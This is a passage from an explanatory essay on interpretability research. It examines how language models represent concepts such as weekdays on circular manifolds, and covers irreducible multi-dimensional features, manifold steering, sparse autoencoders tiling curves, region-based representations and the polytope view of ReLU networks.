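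Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards. The association was weak, although Tětková and colleagues call it strong. The correlation was 0.24 when they measured convexity along straight lines and 0.22 along shortest paths, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variance in recall.

If a region is exactly convex, a unit of several neurons can match it as closely as desired. Partial convexity guarantees much less. Suppose the examples of a class sit at the three corners of a triangle, and the network assigns the triangle's edges to this class but its middle to another. Every straight line between two examples stays inside the class, so the convexity score is perfect. But the middle lies in the convex hull of the class, so no unit can separate the two classes. A low score doesn't rule out separation, because the points on these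 lines that fall outside the class may be where there are no real inputs.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The last column of the table shows how the first coordinate changes from each day to the next.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
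| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.68 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | +0.68 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | +0.85 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | +0.38 |

A neuron that subtracts 0.8 from the first coordinate is active only on Monday. Rotating its weight vector in steps of 51.4 degrees gives a similar neuron for each of the other days, so a single half-space can separate any day from the other six.

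However, no single direction holds the cyclic order. After seven steps, the score along any direction is back where it started, so the steps add up to zero and can't all go the same way. In the plane, moving to the next day is always the same rotation. A network can therefore have one curve for the variable "day of the week" in one layer and one neuron for each day in the next.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature really needs more than one dimension. They allow a feature to be a vector and call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways:

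- The two parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The distribution is a mixture of separate pieces, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two independent parts or show it to be a mixture. Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. For independence, they look for the rotation at which the two parts carry the least information about each other. For mixtures, they look for the thin, flat band that contains the largest share of the points. With the seven days on a circle, a thin band can contain at most two days, or 29 per cent of the points if all days are equally common. If each day had its own axis, six of the seven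 would have a value of zero on any given axis, so a band could contain 86 per cent. Under the strict definition, the seven points on the circle are a mixture because a line can pass through two of them, so the weekday circle is irreducible only as a matter of degree.

To find such features, the team grouped SAE features whose decoder directions were similar, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the shapes that appeared. In GPT-2, three groups showed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 when the two measures of irreducibility were combined. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked the strength of the feature, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

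### Does the model use the circle?

GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, so having a circle is not enough to calculate with it. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from these two models' activation vectors to positions on a circle. They moved the vector for one day to the position of another and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with one for the other day. In Mistral, it worked nearly as well with the plane they had found through the SAE.

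This is strong evidence that later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question. It doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as ordinary decimal addition requires, not every 12. The circular layout and the calculation can therefore have different periods.

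### Steering along the curve

If a variable's values lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday in the table is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where none of the seven neurons is active. The Monday and Tuesday neurons are both active halfway along the arc between those two days.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances along curves with straight-line distances in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, they averaged the activation vectors in layer 28, near the output, for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when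 they used straight-line distances between activation vectors. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

They then replaced the model's activation vector with points along each route. Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, reports that the straight line also made the model predict words that aren't weekdays.

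Smooth steering suggests that points between Monday and Tuesday are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a gradual change there leads almost directly to a gradual change in probabilities, whatever the earlier layers represent.

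They also tested whether anything occupies the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc.

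In ordinary web text, the vectors for a given day seemed widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

Their evidence makes it unlikely that the weekday circle is a continuous clock, but this finding may not apply to other curves. There are only seven weekdays, whereas temperature and colour vary continuously, and the team has yet to test such concepts. The curve can still be a useful route for steering even if the points between its clusters have no meaning.

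### Capturing a curve or tiling it

An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features whose directions span the space containing the curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this "capture". The SAE can instead tile the curve with many features, each active on a short stretch.

The seven days show why training may lead to tiling. Four features with the decoder directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every point in the plane, but their total activation averages 1.27 over the seven days. Seven features that each point at one day can rebuild the days with a total activation of 1 for each day. A penalty on total activation therefore favours one feature per day, even though the days form a single circle.

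The paper tests this on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Top-K SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate k of about 4. With a smaller k, the SAEs broke each shape into pieces that hardly shared any features. With a larger k, many redundant features were active at every point, which the paper calls dilution.

In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs all seemed to be in this diluted state. For shapes such as those of weekdays, colours and temperatures, adding features to a group kept improving the reconstruction well after the features outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupied. Among the features for calendar years, for example, some were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade.

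Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features. Two SAEs can divide the same circle at different points and reconstruct it equally well. The individual features would then be partly arbitrary, even though both sets cover the same curve.

Features that tile a curve are also hard to identify as a group. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their decoder directions, but features at opposite ends of a curve can point in very different directions. The later team got clearer groups by measuring how often features were active together, adjusted for how common each one was. Features that tile a curve can stand out on this measure because they are almost never active at the same time. The team compared only three features for each of three concepts, and they describe such grouping as an unreliable workaround until better tools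 exist.

### Regions with their own directions

Another approach is to let the useful directions differ from place to place. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping regions. They describe an activation vector in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the region's centre, the ten columns of Wₖ are directions that apply only inside the region, and z gives the position along them. One region in Llama covered films, and its local directions separated genres. Another covered the single word "National", and its directions distinguished the contexts in which the word appeared.

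The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each region, so the boundaries between regions can be curved. This lets a region enclose a concept that has neighbours on every side, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the fit unchanged, so the local directions have no preferred axes and only the subspace they span has a definite meaning.

Shafran and colleagues could usually steer the models better by moving activation vectors towards a region's centre than by using SAE features, and the score for coherence and fit to the concept was typically twice as high. Their method also beat a strong competitor that uses labels on five of eight tasks that test how well a method finds where a model stores a given variable. These results are useful in practice, but they don't show that the models themselves use such regions. The researchers chose how many regions and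 local directions to use, and broad concepts such as emotions still took several neighbouring regions to represent, much as a curve takes several SAE features.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest why transformers might form regions. An attention head averages vectors using positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in their convex hull. The model then adds the outputs of several heads. In the vision model DINOv2, an image patch might combine "rabbit" from a set of animals, "brown" from a set of colours and "fluffy" from a set of textures. If so, a concept is a landmark that a vector can approach, and moving the vector too far in the same direction takes it out of the region where the concept applies. Fel and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis, with only preliminary evidence.

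### The polytope view

A ReLU network divides its activation space into regions. Each neuron is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the rest of the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The points that share an on-off pattern form a polytope, which is an intersection of half-spaces. Engels and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Sid Black and colleagues to interpret networks through these polytopes, on the grounds that a direction is reliable only where few boundaries cross it.

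The case for the polytope view rests on what happens when a vector gets longer. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1.5). An input of 1 gives (1, 0), and an input of 2 gives (2, 0.5), which points in a different direction. If a direction stood for a concept and length only for its strength, doubling the input should not have changed the output's direction. The polytope view attributes the change to the second neuron, which switches on when the input passes 1.5.

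Critics reply that transformers normalise the residual stream before each block processes it. This makes a vector's overall length hard to use, so training should favour codes in which only direction matters. Defenders accept that this may be true but say the two views are compatible. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, lengthening a vector never takes it out of its polytope.

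A more serious objection is that every ReLU network has polytopes, even an untrained one, so their existence isn't evidence that they carry meaning. They are also very numerous. Zhang and colleagues note that a region defined by the state of every neuron can be too small to match a concept, so their units fix the state of only a few chosen neurons. Tětková and colleagues add that the region for a whole class is a union of many polytopes, which need not be convex. Directions for "sunny" and "duck" can be added to combine the two concepts, but there is no comparable rule for combining two sets of polytopes.

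Many current language models have no exact polytopes, because their activation functions are smooth. The weekday experiments suggest that a looser version of the idea still applies to them. Gupta and colleagues found seven zones in which small changes to the activation vector had little effect on later layers, with more sensitive zones in between. They caution that nobody fully understands why such stable zones form.

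### What this means for the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every feature lies along a line, and that an activation vector is a sum of a few features. They reject only the first. In their version, each term of the sum can be a vector in its own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal. They consider the circle of weekday representations linear because it lies in a plane.

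Here, too, only some of the claims that Park and colleagues distinguished hold. A linear probe can detect each day, and two weighted sums give the position on the circle. But "one day later" has no common direction, because the seven differences between neighbouring days add up to zero. The vector that moves Monday to Tuesday moves Tuesday to a point outside the circle instead of to Wednesday.

The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every concept is a single direction, but it is consistent with the wider claim that concepts occupy flat subspaces and add together. The wider claim is harder to test. Any set of activation vectors lies in some flat subspace, if only the whole space, so the claim is informative only if the subspaces are small and the features in them add. Evidence against it would be a concept whose effect depends on what else is in the vector, in a way that no sum can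 reproduce. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported nonlinear codes for sequences in 2024, but in recurrent networks, not transformers.

The more common multi-dimensional features are, the more the one-dimensional version gets wrong. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They don't know whether this is because few exist, because their search missed them, or because most have more than two dimensions.
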